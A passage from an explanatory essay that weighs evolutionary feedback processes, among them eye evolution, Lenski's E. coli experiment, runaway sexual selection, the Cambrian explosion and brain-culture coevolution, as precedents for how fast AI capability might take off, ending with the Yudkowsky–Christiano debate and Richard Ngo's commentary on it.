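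The model also leaves out much of what an animal needs to see. It starts with working light-sensitive cells, so it doesn't cover how the chemistry of detecting light evolved. It also omits the nerves and brain that process the image, and the genes and cell movements that build an eye in an embryo. In another experiment, Tiwary and colleagues found that larger neural networks improved their virtual animals' performance only if the eyes also became sharper, and that beyond a certain point, sharper eyes brought little benefit without a larger network. The estimate of 364,000 generations therefore covers only the shape and optics of an eye, and the whole visual system could have taken far longer to evolve.

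### Duplicated genes and reused parts

Research on genes and proteins has since explained where many of the missing parts came from. All animal vision depends on opsins, proteins that hold a small molecule derived from vitamin A. Light changes the shape of this molecule, which causes the opsin to send a signal into the cell. Opsins belong to a large family of proteins, most of which detect chemicals such as hormones and odor molecules. Nilsson thinks opsins may have started out as chemical detectors too, since they still respond to a chemical change, though one caused by light.

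An early opsin would have stopped working in bright light, because each molecule needs resetting after absorbing light. In Nilsson's reconstruction, the opsin gene was accidentally duplicated, and the copy evolved into an enzyme that uses light to reset the opsin. Together, the two proteins could respond to light much more efficiently. Further duplications led to the five main types of visual opsin in vertebrates, four for colour vision and one for dim light. The order of these duplications is uncertain, and *Tandem Gene Clusters as Phylogenetic Anchors Reveal the Hidden History* (2025) discusses competing accounts of it.

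Some changes in opsins are larger than the 1 percent steps of Nilsson and Pelger's model. Oakley and Pankey describe an experiment in which Yokoyama and colleagues replaced a single amino acid, one of a protein's building blocks, in a zebra finch opsin. This shifted the opsin's peak sensitivity from ultraviolet to blue. The reverse replacement shifted pigeon and chicken opsins from violet to ultraviolet.

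Other parts of the eye also had earlier uses. Some of the proteins that make a lens transparent also protect cells from stress. Many specialized cells in the retina probably descend from cells that did several jobs. Researchers have made fruit flies and frogs grow extra eyes by switching on certain genes in tissue that doesn't normally form eyes. Nilsson suspects that similar reuse of genes in new places gave clams the eyes along the edges of their shells and some worms the eyes on their tentacles.

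Because so many parts were already available, eyes could evolve repeatedly. *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes Reveals Extensive Differences* (2025) reports at least nine separate origins among jellyfish. Squid and vertebrates both have camera eyes, in which a single lens focuses light onto a retina, but *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* (2025) notes that their last common ancestor had no image-forming eye. Even so, *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling* (2024) estimates that about 67 percent of the genes active in both kinds of eye go back to a common ancestor. Nilsson and Pelger's calculation starts after most of this preparation, which is one reason its estimate of the time needed is so short.

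### How vertebrates got their eyes

In February 2026, George Kafetzis, Michael Bok, Tom Baden and Nilsson published a reconstruction in *Current Biology* suggesting that the vertebrate eye evolved far less directly than in Nilsson and Pelger's sequence. They compared the eyes and light-sensitive cells of 36 major groups of living animals, as they explain in Business Standard's *Our modern vision evolved from ancient one-eyed worm creature, finds study*. These cells consistently occur in pairs on the sides of the face, where they help animals steer, and on the midline of the head, where they distinguish day from night and up from down.

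The researchers concluded that the ancestor of vertebrates, a worm-like animal that lived about 600 million years ago, gave up swimming and burrowed into the seabed to filter food from the water. It no longer needed to steer, so it lost its paired eyes, which use a lot of energy. The cells on the midline survived and developed into a single small eye. Its descendants later returned to swimming, perhaps within a few million years, and vision became useful for steering again. Small cups formed on each side of the midline eye, separated from it and moved to the sides of the head, where they became the paired eyes of vertebrates. Other parts of the midline eye became the pineal organ, which produces the sleep hormone melatonin.

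This account explains why the vertebrate retina develops from the brain while the eyes of insects and squid develop from the skin. It is an inference from living animals, and some details are unknown. Nilsson told SciTechDaily, in *Humans Owe Their Eyes to a Tiny One-Eyed “Cyclops”*, that the lost paired eyes might have formed simple images or been only light-sensitive cells.

The researchers date the loss and return of paired eyes to between 600 and 540 million years ago. At one generation a year, Nilsson and Pelger's sequence would fit into that period about 165 times. If both estimates are roughly right, the timing depended more on the animal's way of life than on how fast selection can reshape an eye. The way of life determined whether the benefits of better vision outweighed its drawbacks, and vision got worse during a period when they did not.

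### How much feedback the eye contains

The evolution of the eye is mainly a cascade. Shading made it useful to have cells facing in different directions. Folded membranes made a cup eye practical, and once further folding brought little benefit, a lens became useful. Each stage changed which variations were useful, but a better eye did not make mutations more frequent, inheritance more reliable or generations shorter.

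Nilsson and Pelger's model cannot show whether the eye's evolution sped itself up, because it assumes a constant rate. A trait changes by 0.005 percent every generation, however well the animal can see. This assumption sets the exponent e to one in the equation from the previous section.

In nature, a better eye could strengthen selection for further improvements. An animal that begins to hunt by sight may benefit more from sharp vision than one that only follows the light. If the intensity of selection rose tenfold, the remaining changes would take a tenth of the time. Better eyes may also have driven competition between predators and prey, and the light switch hypothesis attributes the rapid spread of new animal groups in the Cambrian period to this competition. But a better eye can also weaken selection, since an animal that already sees well enough for its way of life gains little from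 seeing better. According to Nilsson, this is probably why many invertebrates have an eye filled with transparent material that never became a lens.

The growing stock of reusable genes is closer to recursion. Each duplicated gene adds material that later evolution can modify, and Nilsson regards reuse as one of the standard ways organisms become more able to evolve. This probably made later eyes easier to evolve than the first ones. But the duplications did not depend on how well an animal could see, so the feedback from better vision to faster evolution was weak at most.

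The eye is therefore poor evidence about recursive self-improvement. AI systems that do AI research would work on the process that produces their successors, whereas an eye has no such influence on mutation or inheritance. The eye's evolution does give some support to premise 3 of the sceptical argument, that improvement meets general obstacles. Gains from stacking membranes diminished, and a shortage of light limited one design after another. But a lens then allowed far more progress than further stacking could have, so diminishing returns from one method did not mean that improvement was nearly over.

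The small size of the steps also doesn't explain why the process took so long by human standards. If each generation lasted an hour instead of a year, the same 364,000 generations would take about 42 years. Mutation rates and mate selection, Newman's examples from evolution, are a better test of the sceptical argument than the eye, because changes in either can alter how evolution itself works.

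## Evolutionary processes that feed on their own results

Evolution can change how later evolution works. Offspring inherit their parents' mutation rate, so selection can raise or lower it. Where females choose their mates, the choices of one generation affect which preferences the next generation inherits. Biologists have measured changing mutation rates in the laboratory and modeled mate choice mathematically. They still disagree about whether competition between predators and prey sped up the early evolution of animals, and about how gradual evolution is over millions of years.

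### The long-term experiment with E. coli

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE) with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all from a single ancestral strain. The purpose was to test how much evolution depends on chance events in its own history, according to *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008). Every day, researchers transfer one hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid that contains a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, and run out of food. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample that they can revive later. *Return of the coli*, a post on the LTEE website, reports that the experiment resumed at 82,000 generations at Michigan State University, after some years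 in Texas.

To measure fitness, the researchers mix evolved bacteria with a reference strain, let them compete for the same glucose and divide the evolved bacteria's growth rate by the reference strain's. Fitter bacteria grow faster, but the hundredfold dilution fixes the number of generations per day. The design therefore rules out a feedback loop in which improvement shortens the cycle time.

Wiser and colleagues (2013) measured fitness at 41 points over the first 50,000 generations and compared two formulas for average fitness. In both, w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations.

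Hyperbolic: w = 1 + 0.7007 t / (t + 4,431)

Power law: w = (1 + 0.00515 t)^0.095

The hyperbolic curve can never rise above 1.70, whereas the power law keeps rising, though ever more slowly, without limit. The power law fitted the data better, and when Wiser and colleagues fitted it to only the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted the later ones accurately.

*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) then tested both formulas on new data from more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, using samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. Fitness showed no sign of reaching a ceiling. It rose by 5.1 percent over those 20,000 generations, while the power law had predicted 3.9 percent and the hyperbolic curve only 1.3 percent.

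The slowdown was nevertheless severe. By the power law, the first 10,000 generations, or about four years of daily transfers, raised fitness by 46 percent, while the 10,000 generations after generation 50,000 raised it by 1.7 percent. Differentiating the power law gives an exponent e of about −9.5 in the equation dA/dt = c × Aᵉ, where A is fitness w, so every 1 percent rise in fitness cuts the rate of further improvement by about 9 percent. Human research with a b of 0.5 would have an e of 0.5. The −9.5 figure depends on the choice of growth rate as the scale, but few processes show such well-documented diminishing returns.

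Lenski and colleagues attribute the slowdown to two mechanisms. The fitter a bacterium already is, the less a helpful mutation tends to benefit it. These bacteria also reproduce without sex, so they cannot combine helpful mutations that arise in different cells. The lineages compete until one takes over, and the helpful mutations in the others are lost.

The smooth curve is an average over several populations and a long time. In slides for a talk, Lenski (2017) contrasted it with the short-term record of a single population, in which fitness rises in steps as mutations of large effect take over one after another.

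### Populations with higher mutation rates

By generation 50,000, six of the twelve populations had evolved mutation rates roughly a hundred times higher than their ancestor's. These populations, called hypermutators, have defects in genes that repair DNA or break down molecules that damage it. They are the best candidate in evolution for a search process that speeds itself up.

The LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates* explains how such a defect can spread even though most mutations are harmful. The ancestor had about 0.0005 mutations per genome per generation. A hundredfold increase brings this to 0.05, so about 95 percent of a hypermutator's offspring still have no new mutation. The harmful mutations in the rest lower its fitness by only about 1 percent. Damage to any of a dozen or so genes can produce a hypermutator, so new ones keep arising as selection removes them. At any time, they make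 up perhaps 0.05 percent of a population.

Each hypermutator is a hundred times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next helpful mutation that takes over the population. The chance that the winner comes from this small minority is therefore about 5 percent. If it does, the defective repair gene spreads along with the helpful mutation. After fourteen such takeovers, the probability that this has happened at least once is

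1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51 percent

A hypermutator is then very hard to displace, because at 1 percent of the population it is as likely as the other 99 percent to produce the next beneficial mutation that takes over.

The gain in fitness was small. Three of the nine populations that Lenski and colleagues tested were hypermutators, and they were fitter than the other six at all three time points. But the standard deviation of fitness between populations was only about 5 percent with the hypermutators and 3 percent without them. If a hypermutator population was 5 percent fitter, the power law implies that a normal population would need about 1.7 times as many generations to reach the same fitness. On this rough estimate, a hundredfold increase in mutations less than doubled the speed of adaptation, which implies an elasticity of about 0.1. Competition between lineages wastes extra mutations, much as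 duplicated work wastes researchers' effort in Jones's model.

Other experiments also found little benefit from higher mutation rates. In *Inactivation of a Mismatch-Repair System Diversifies Genotypic Landscape of Escherichia coli During Adaptive Laboratory Evolution*, strains without a DNA repair gene improved faster at first. After 800 generations, they grew 2.45 times as fast as their ancestor, compared with 2.29 times for normal strains, and both had plateaued. The results in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Asexual Hypermutators Adapting to a Novel Environment* are generally inconsistent with the idea that higher mutation rates speed adaptation.

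High mutation rates also become less useful as a population improves. Once the available benefits have shrunk to around 1 percent, avoiding harmful mutations is worth as much as finding helpful ones. In one LTEE population, two lineages independently evolved mutation rates about half as high, which reduced the fitness lost to harmful mutations to about 0.5 percent. Couce and Tenaillon (2019), in *Mutation bias and GC content shape antimutator invasions*, note that theory predicts hypermutators will eventually go extinct because they accumulate too many harmful mutations.

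The feedback was therefore real but weak. The higher mutation rate brought one modest speed-up, which did not lead to others. Selection cannot favor a trait for its future benefits, so a better way of producing mutations can spread only after it happens to produce a helpful one.

### The jump to citrate

The liquid in the experiment also contains plenty of citrate, which keeps iron available to the bacteria. *E. coli* normally cannot take in citrate when oxygen is present. None of the twelve populations used this second source of food for about 31,000 generations, or 13 years of daily transfers. Then bacteria in one population began to grow on it.

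In *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli in a novel citrate-only resource environment*, Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues divide the evolution of citrate use into three phases. In the first, a mutation improved the bacteria's use of acetate, a waste product of feeding on glucose, and happened to make their metabolism more suitable for citrate. In the second, an accidental duplication of DNA activated a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell. The new ability was weak, as new traits usually are. It survived partly because large, easy improvements had become rare by then, so no rival lineage drove it out. In the third phase, further mutations improved the ability.

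The population then grew several-fold. None of the other eleven populations could use citrate even after 70,000 generations, although at least five were hypermutators. Mutating faster evidently did not make up for lacking the right sequence of mutations.

Once this population could use citrate, Wiser and colleagues left it out of their fitness data because the standard competition test no longer worked for it. They had a good reason, but the exclusion means that the smooth average fitness curve omits the most abrupt change in the experiment.

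The jump did not start a runaway process either. Blount and colleagues used citrate users from generation 33,000 to start twelve new populations with citrate as their only food. After 2,500 generations, all twelve had adapted in some respects, but many cells were dying, and some of the evolved bacteria grew less well than their ancestors. Citrate use was a step in a cascade that opened up a new way of life, which the bacteria then improved at an ordinary pace.

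### Runaway sexual selection

The geneticist Ronald Fisher described a feedback loop between ornaments and the preference for them. If some females prefer males with long tails, their offspring tend to inherit genes for long tails from their fathers and genes for the preference from their mothers, so the two kinds of genes often end up in the same animals. When long-tailed males have more offspring, the preference spreads too. Long tails then become an even greater advantage in finding a mate, although they may be useless or harmful in every other way.

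Russell Lande wrote the first formal model of this process, which *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* summarizes. Let z be the average tail length of the males and y the average strength of the females' preference. The tail length that is best for survival is θ. The strength of sexual selection is b, and c is the strength of the natural selection that pulls tails back towards θ. The two forces balance when

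z = θ + (b/c) × y

This equation describes a line, because there is a balancing tail length for every strength of preference. Whether tails stay near the line depends on two genetic quantities: G_mm, the genetic variance in tail length, and G_mf, the genetic covariance between tail length and preference, which measures how strongly the two go together. The condition for runaway is

(G_mf / G_mm) × b > c

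The condition is equivalent to a loop gain above one. If selection lengthens the average tail by one centimetre, the preference rises by G_mf / G_mm as a by-product. The stronger preference then raises the balancing tail length by b/c times that amount. One trip round the loop thus gives

k = (b/c) × (G_mf / G_mm)

For example, suppose G_mf / G_mm is 0.2. If sexual selection is four times as strong as natural selection, k is 0.8, and the total increase in tail length settles at five times the initial increase. If sexual selection is six times as strong, k is 1.2, and tail length keeps moving away from any balance.

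The condition for a runaway may be hard to meet. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* describes simulations of up to 10,000 generations in which the researchers put the evolved genetic values into Lande's formula. For one of their models of mate choice, the formula did not predict a runaway in any simulation.

In Lande's simple version, a runaway never ends, because k is the same for long and short tails and choosiness doesn't reduce the females' fitness. Real ornaments become more dangerous as they grow. *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* includes a model in which the ornament reduces male fitness very little at first, but the reduction rises rapidly. In Lande's terms, c increases with tail length until k drops below one. The same paper explains that if choosing a mate also reduces female fitness, tails and preferences typically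 have a single point of balance instead of a whole line, although a runaway can still occur in many such models. *Predation drives complex eco-evolutionary dynamics in sexually selected traits* treats the danger from predators as the disadvantage of display, and in some cases its equations have no stable balance.

Each round of runaway sexual selection takes at least one generation, and inherited variation limits how far a trait can move in that time. Sceptics of fast takeoff can therefore cite it as a good example of a self-sustaining process that soon reaches a ceiling. The ceiling is low because the process does nothing to help the animals survive. As a tail gets longer, each further increase harms survival more, and the added length does not make mutation or inheritance work any better.

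### Arms races and the Cambrian explosion

When predators become faster, slow prey are more likely to die, so selection for speed in prey grows stronger. Faster prey strengthen selection for speed in predators. Biologists call this an evolutionary arms race. An arms race raises only one of the three numbers in Nilsson and Pelger's formula for the eye, the intensity of selection.

An arms race can speed up evolution a good deal by intensifying selection, but only up to a point. Even if only the best 1 percent of animals became parents, they would exceed the average by about 2.7 standard deviations. Such selection would be some 270 times as intense as the weak selection that Nilsson and Pelger assumed, but few species could survive such losses for long.

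The Cambrian explosion is the most famous suspected arms race. Fossils of bilaterians, the large group of animals that includes insects, molluscs and vertebrates, appear abruptly around the start of the Cambrian period, about 539 million years ago. According to the zoologist Andrew Parker's light switch hypothesis, the explosion began once some animals could hunt by sight. Their prey then needed armour, speed or camouflage, and the predators in turn needed better eyes and weapons.

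The length of the Cambrian explosion depends on what one measures. Paterson and colleagues found that trilobites, a group of armoured sea animals, were already evolving at close to their later, normal rate by about 521 million years ago. If the explosion began with the Cambrian, it lasted at most 18 million years, or up to 18 million generations for an animal that breeds once a year.

*Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution during the middle Ediacaran to earliest Cambrian* (Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues, 2026) estimates how quickly each branch of the animal family tree changed, using 203 genes and 2,232 physical traits from 16 major animal groups. The rates rose during the Ediacaran, the period before the Cambrian. Most of the fastest changes in physical traits came in the last ten million years of the Ediacaran. Peak rates were generally about ten times the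 background rate, but the branch leading to the arthropods, which include insects and trilobites, reached about ninety times the average.

Guo and colleagues conclude that there was no specifically Cambrian explosion in the rate of evolution. They think most of the new features evolved earlier, and the Cambrian brought an explosion in the number of species and their ways of life. Fossil counts fit this distinction. *The evolutionary dynamics of the early Palaeozoic marine biodiversity accumulation* finds that new genera (groups of closely related species) appeared and died out much faster in the Cambrian than afterwards.

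This timing is a problem for the light switch hypothesis but doesn't refute it. Guo and colleagues used 299 traits of the nervous system and sense organs to test the broader idea that better senses and nervous systems drove the explosion. They judged it perhaps the explanation least compatible with the fossils, because these traits began to change faster well before the Cambrian. However, the highest rates came from a few short branches, where estimates are uncertain. Guo and colleagues also point out that a trait has to evolve before it can affect other animals, so we should expect a delay. Eyes could have evolved in the Ediacaran and transformed predation later.

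Traits related to development and reproduction were the first to enter their period of fastest change. Changes in how embryos develop may have widened the range of variation available to selection. That would be closer to recursion than an arms race is, because evolution would have increased its own ability to produce new forms. But the order of these changes does not prove that the earlier ones caused the later ones, and the environment could also have been the cause.

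It is also unclear what ended the acceleration. Guo and colleagues do not trust the later slowdown in their own data, because their sample contains few recent branches, and long branches average out short episodes of fast change. The trilobites are better evidence that one group slowed down early. The acceleration was modest for an explosion, and runaway feedback is not needed to explain a tenfold increase that lasts for millions of years.

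### Long stasis and short bursts

The palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium, which holds that species usually change little for most of their existence, and that change is concentrated in short episodes when new species split off. The theory addresses a puzzle that *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts* calls the paradox of macroevolutionary stasis. Living populations can change quickly over a few generations, but these changes do not seem to add up over millions of years.

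Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues examined the puzzle in *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts* (2011), using more than 8,000 measurements of vertebrate body size. Body size moved up and down within limits over periods shorter than about a million years, but the differences between related animals increased with time over periods of 1 to 360 million years. The best-fitting model combined small fluctuations with rare but substantial bursts of change.

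The million years in the paper's title is roughly how long lasting differences take to become noticeable, and bursts in any one lineage can be much further apart. *Pulsed evolution shaped modern vertebrate body sizes* (Landis and Schraiber, 2017) analysed 66 vertebrate groups containing almost 10,000 species. Their summary in TheScienceBreaker, *The sudden sprints of evolution*, estimates that jumps occur about once every ten million years. Models with jumps gave the best explanation in about a third of the groups.

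The cause of the bursts is uncertain. Uyeda and colleagues suggest that the short-term fluctuations follow local conditions, while a burst marks a permanent move to a different way of life. Oregon State University, where Uyeda worked, said climate change alone did not seem to explain the bursts, because many species stayed much the same while the climate changed dramatically. The biologist Jerry Coyne, writing on Why Evolution Is True in *Want evolutionary change wait a million years* (2011), was not convinced by the explanation and wanted to see the pattern tested on traits other than body size.

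Later studies of individual groups also mostly concern size. *Convergent evolution of giant size in eurypterids* finds that extinct sea scorpions repeatedly evolved giant size in rapid bursts, regardless of temperature or oxygen levels. *Environmental drivers of body size evolution in crocodile-line archosaurs* finds that body size in crocodiles and their extinct relatives evolved at a stable background rate, with short periods of faster change.

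*General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism*, however, argues that such bursts are compatible with Darwin's view of evolution as gradual. It identifies 417 large changes in mammal body size, which it describes as possibly abrupt. On average, a species ended up more than five times larger or smaller than its ancestor, and occasionally a hundred times.

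Both descriptions can be right. At Nilsson and Pelger's slow rate of 0.005 percent per generation, a fivefold change takes about 32,000 generations, or about 160,000 years at five years per generation. An observer at the time would notice nothing, but the change would look like a jump in a record that covers tens of millions of years.

### Which cases support gradualism

The fitness curves from Lenski's experiment are the strongest biological evidence for gradual improvement. Gains kept shrinking, and even a hundredfold increase in mutations made little difference. Runaway sexual selection supports the weaker claim that a feedback loop may speed up for a while and then stop. The Cambrian case is ambiguous because nobody has shown that feedback caused the faster evolution.

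The citrate jump and the bursts in body size show that past change was not uniformly gradual. After 30,000 generations without citrate use, an observer of the experiment could reasonably have concluded that the bacteria would never evolve the ability. A long period without change is therefore weak evidence that a process will stay slow, especially if its next step depends on a rare combination of earlier ones.

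However, these abrupt changes are not precedents for an intelligence explosion. In each case a lineage reached a new way of life and then stabilised, with no sign that the change made the next one come sooner. Premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that nearly all feedback processes unfolded slowly or levelled off, is consistent with these cases if "slowly" refers to calendar time, but not if it means that change always came in small, regular steps. As with the eye, the calendar time depends on both the length of a generation and the strength of the feedback.

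## Human brains and accumulated culture

Genes pass only from parents to offspring, but people can learn from anyone at any age, so knowledge could change within a generation while brains changed over thousands. Many researchers think that brain evolution and the accumulation of knowledge drove each other. Sceptics of a fast AI takeoff point to the millions of years this feedback took, while those who expect a fast takeoff point to how far it carried humans ahead of chimpanzees.

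### How brains and culture reinforce each other

Many animals have culture in the broad sense that they learn behaviour from each other. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes cumulative culture more narrowly, as new ideas building on older ones until people can do things that nobody could have invented alone. Researchers call this the ratchet effect, because the gains do not slip back.

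The archaeologist Alastair Key explains in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026) how culture and genes can form a feedback loop. (Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line.) Suppose a group learns to cut meat with sharp stone flakes. Members whose hands and brains suit the task get more food and have more children, so their genes become more common. Their descendants use flakes more skilfully and come to depend on them. Better tools are then more useful to the group and spread more easily, which strengthens selection for the same hands and brains.

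A richer diet may also have made larger brains possible, since brains use a lot of energy. Under Aiello and Wheeler's "expensive tissue hypothesis", this diet allowed hominins to manage with a smaller gut, and the energy saved went into a larger brain. Key adds a feedback loop with culture, in which hunting skills and tools improved the diet, and a larger brain made such skills easier to learn. The gut shrank about 2.0 to 1.8 million years ago, around when the early human species *Homo erectus* appeared.

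Experiments with living people support some of the links. As Key recounts, Morgan and colleagues found that people learn stone toolmaking better when someone actively teaches them, especially with language. Hecht and colleagues trained volunteers to make hand axes and saw changes in the connections between their brain regions. The volunteers' skill also varied with the structure of those connections, so natural selection could have acted on such differences.

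The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the best-known case for the whole loop in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argued that once a group's know-how exceeded what one person could invent, learning from others became the most valuable mental skill, and selection for it enlarged the brain. Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018). In the model, a larger brain can hold more useful knowledge but is harder to maintain. Brains and knowledge drive each other sharply upwards only under a narrow set of conditions, including accurate copying. This would explain why the loop took off in only one line of apes.

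Cause and effect are hard to separate in the fossils. A 1.42-million-year-old *Homo erectus* hand bone has a small projection that steadies the middle of the hand under heavy loads. Hand axes are more than 300,000 years older. The projection may have made heavy tools practical, or using heavy tools may have given an advantage to people who already had it. Key considers both possible and admits that several of the loops he proposes rest on "logical conjecture". Diet and environment also affect brain size in other primates, so culture was probably never the only cause of human brain growth.

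### The fossil and stone-tool record

Hominin brains roughly tripled in size over two to three million years. With a generation of 20 years, this took 100,000 to 150,000 generations. Taking the middle of that range, the average growth per generation was

ln 3 / 125,000 ≈ 0.000009

or about 0.001 percent. Nilsson and Pelger's deliberately pessimistic rate for the eye was 0.005 percent, about five times as fast. Long generations therefore explain only part of the slowness. Selection for larger brains must have been weak on average, or their energy costs must have cancelled much of the benefit. The growth was also uneven. Key reports that brains grew within species as well as between them, at different rates, and only slowly within *Homo erectus*.

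Stone tools provide a more detailed record, though archaeologists keep revising its dates. These are the ones in Key's review.

| Years ago | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Oldest known stone tools, at Lomekwi in Kenya |
| 2.9 million | Oldest known Oldowan tools, which are simple flakes struck from a stone core |
| 1.76 million | Oldest known Acheulean tools, including hand axes worked on both sides |
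| 1.5 million | Systematic production of bone tools |
| 780,000 | Definite use of fire, which may have begun much earlier |
| 400,000 | Wooden spears, digging sticks and structures, at the latest |
| 320,000 to 280,000 | Levallois method, in which the toolmaker shapes a core so that it yields a flake of a planned form |

The Acheulean tradition lasted almost one and a half million years, or more than 70,000 generations, and its makers kept to the same basic design of hand axe. One explanation would be that they repeatedly lost the skill and had to reinvent it. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on the older Oldowan tools and found no gap between dated African sites long enough to suggest that toolmaking had died out. The hand axe design may even have lasted because toolmakers taught it accurately and rarely innovated.

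Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, compared the steps needed to make tools spanning 3.3 million years to find when tools became too complex for one person to invent. They placed that point in the Middle Pleistocene. According to their summary, reposted in Bownds's *Cumulative human culture began ~600,000 years ago, during the Middle Pleistocene* (2024), tools stayed simple until about 600,000 years ago. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) adds that cumulative culture may predate the split between Neanderthals and modern humans. Consistent evidence of hearths and of stone blades fixed to handles also comes from the Middle Pleistocene.

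Other researchers have reached similar dates by asking how hard the tools are to learn. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. Experiments suggest that many late Acheulean tools would be difficult or impossible for people to master alone or just by watching. Fixing a stone point to a shaft, for example, involves preparing the parts separately and joining them with an adhesive. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* also treats the carefully planned flaking on some late hand axes as evidence of cumulative culture. This technique has been found at the Israeli site the paper describes and at many others.

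The date of 600,000 years ago is best treated as the latest possible start of cumulative culture. Key accepts that hominins depended on cumulative culture by then, but he also lists earlier innovations, including barbed bone points from 800,000 years ago. Wood, hides and words leave few traces, so knowledge could have accumulated for a long time without showing up in stone tools. Complexity is also hard to measure. *Complexity and technological evolution* examined the common belief that technology becomes more complex over time, but found no dataset that met its standards for testing it.

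If the date is roughly right, brains had been growing for well over a million years before stone tools show clear signs of accumulated culture. Either early culture left little trace, or diet, hunting and social life drove much of the growth. It is therefore uncertain whether a single feedback loop between brains and culture ran slowly for millions of years, as the sceptics claim. The loop may have been too weak to sustain itself for much of that time.

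### Why a small gain in copying can matter so much

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo uses work by Lewis and Laland to explain how a weak feedback loop could become a strong one. If each generation has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts ten generations on average, and raising that chance to 95 percent doubles the average to twenty.

The formula for loop gain extends this to a whole culture. Suppose a group invents one new skill per generation and passes on 90 percent of its existing skills. Its stock of skills settles at 1 / (1 − 0.9), or ten. Now suppose old skills also help people invent new ones, so that every hundred skills lead to seven more per generation. The gain k is 0.90 + 0.07 = 0.97, and the stock settles at about 33 skills. If copying improves to 95 percent, k rises to 1.02, and the stock grows without limit by about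 2 percent per generation.

These numbers are invented, but they show how a gradual improvement in memory or teaching could end a million years of almost no change. The change could still be slow in calendar time, because at 2 percent growth per generation the stock takes about 700 years to double. Some skills are also much easier to copy than others, so people could have kept and improved simple skills long before difficult ones, which would spread the transition over many generations.

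### Yudkowsky and Christiano on chimpanzees

Chimpanzee brains are about a third the size of human brains. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guessed at the chain of changes that separated the two lines. He suggested that modelling other minds helped human ancestors model their own, which supported language. Language then led to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit others. In his terms, this was a cascade under steady selection, and it never began in the chimpanzee line. He acknowledged that he had a sample of one and that natural selection is very different from human thought.

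Yudkowsky argued more forcefully in 2021, when he and Christiano debated takeoff speeds online. He pointed out that selection for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals gave humans brains that later let them build nuclear reactors. Because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he concluded that a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must be able to produce a very large gain in general ability. AI developers might come across a similar change.

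The archaeological record weakens this argument. Our species existed around 300,000 years ago, but for nearly all the time since, humans built nothing like a reactor. Most of the difference in power between modern humans and chimpanzees arose long after the difference in brains, through knowledge that accumulated over thousands of generations. Comparing a modern engineer with a chimpanzee therefore exaggerates the effect of the change in the brain alone. The brain still mattered, since no chimpanzee raised among people has learned engineering.

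Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had given a different reply in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the essay being debated. He expects the world economy to double within four years before it first doubles within one year. This would be far faster than any growth so far, but slower than a takeoff within months.

Christiano, as quoted by Ngo, argues that natural selection in chimpanzees hardly favoured making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so it would not be surprising if simple changes could make them much better at all three. Human intelligence is enormously valuable to groups, but selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little by passing knowledge to the next generation. When conditions changed and selection began to favour these abilities, they could improve quickly because so many easy gains remained. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time.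 They would take each easy gain as soon as they could, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

Yudkowsky objects that a difference between evolution and AI development does not by itself make AI progress smooth, and that Christiano would have to show what curve to expect and why. Yudkowsky accepts that the curve should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability, and he finds it plausible that such ability will first appear in a weak form. But developers could then run the weak system on a hundred times as much computing power, while early humans had no comparable way to enlarge their brains.

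Lenski's bacteria are a problem for the strongest version of Christiano's argument. Selection always favored growth, and citrate could have supported more of it from the first day, yet the bacteria took about 31,000 generations to evolve the ability to use it. Constant selection for a result does not guarantee that it will improve smoothly if the next large gain depends on a rare combination of steps. Christiano could reply that AI developers, unlike natural selection, can plan several steps ahead, but his argument would then depend on how well developers recognize which combinations are worth pursuing.

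### Ngo's challenge

Ngo asks why chimpanzees never developed a richer culture. He gives a rough probability that each of three explanations is the most important:

- **Little benefit (40 percent).** Culture may not help animals much until they have nearly human levels of reasoning and social skill.
- **Little selection (45 percent).** Culture may be useful without natural selection favouring it. Language needs a listener as well as a speaker, speakers can lie, and listeners may never return the favour.
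- **Too much complexity (15 percent).** Animals without strong general abilities may be unable to evolve skills such as learning a language in infancy.

Only the weak-selection explanation clearly supports Christiano. If culture brings little benefit below a certain level of ability, its usefulness jumps at that level, and AI developers could encounter a similar jump however carefully they select for usefulness. The same applies if some skills become easy to add only after others are in place. Muthukrishna and colleagues' narrow conditions and the arithmetic of copying both make the low-benefit explanation plausible. Ngo also points out that altruism evolved in chimpanzees despite similar obstacles, often starting among relatives, so language could have evolved the same way. Still, he thinks a few thousand years of deliberate breeding might well give chimpanzees useful cultural skills, which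 would favour Christiano.

Ngo then questions whether people would do better than natural selection. After Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, the field of AI dismissed neural networks, which later became its main method. Ngo suspects that researchers who had seen only chimpanzees would not have predicted how much culture could achieve. An idea that works better with more computing power also produces a larger jump if it is found late, when computers have improved.

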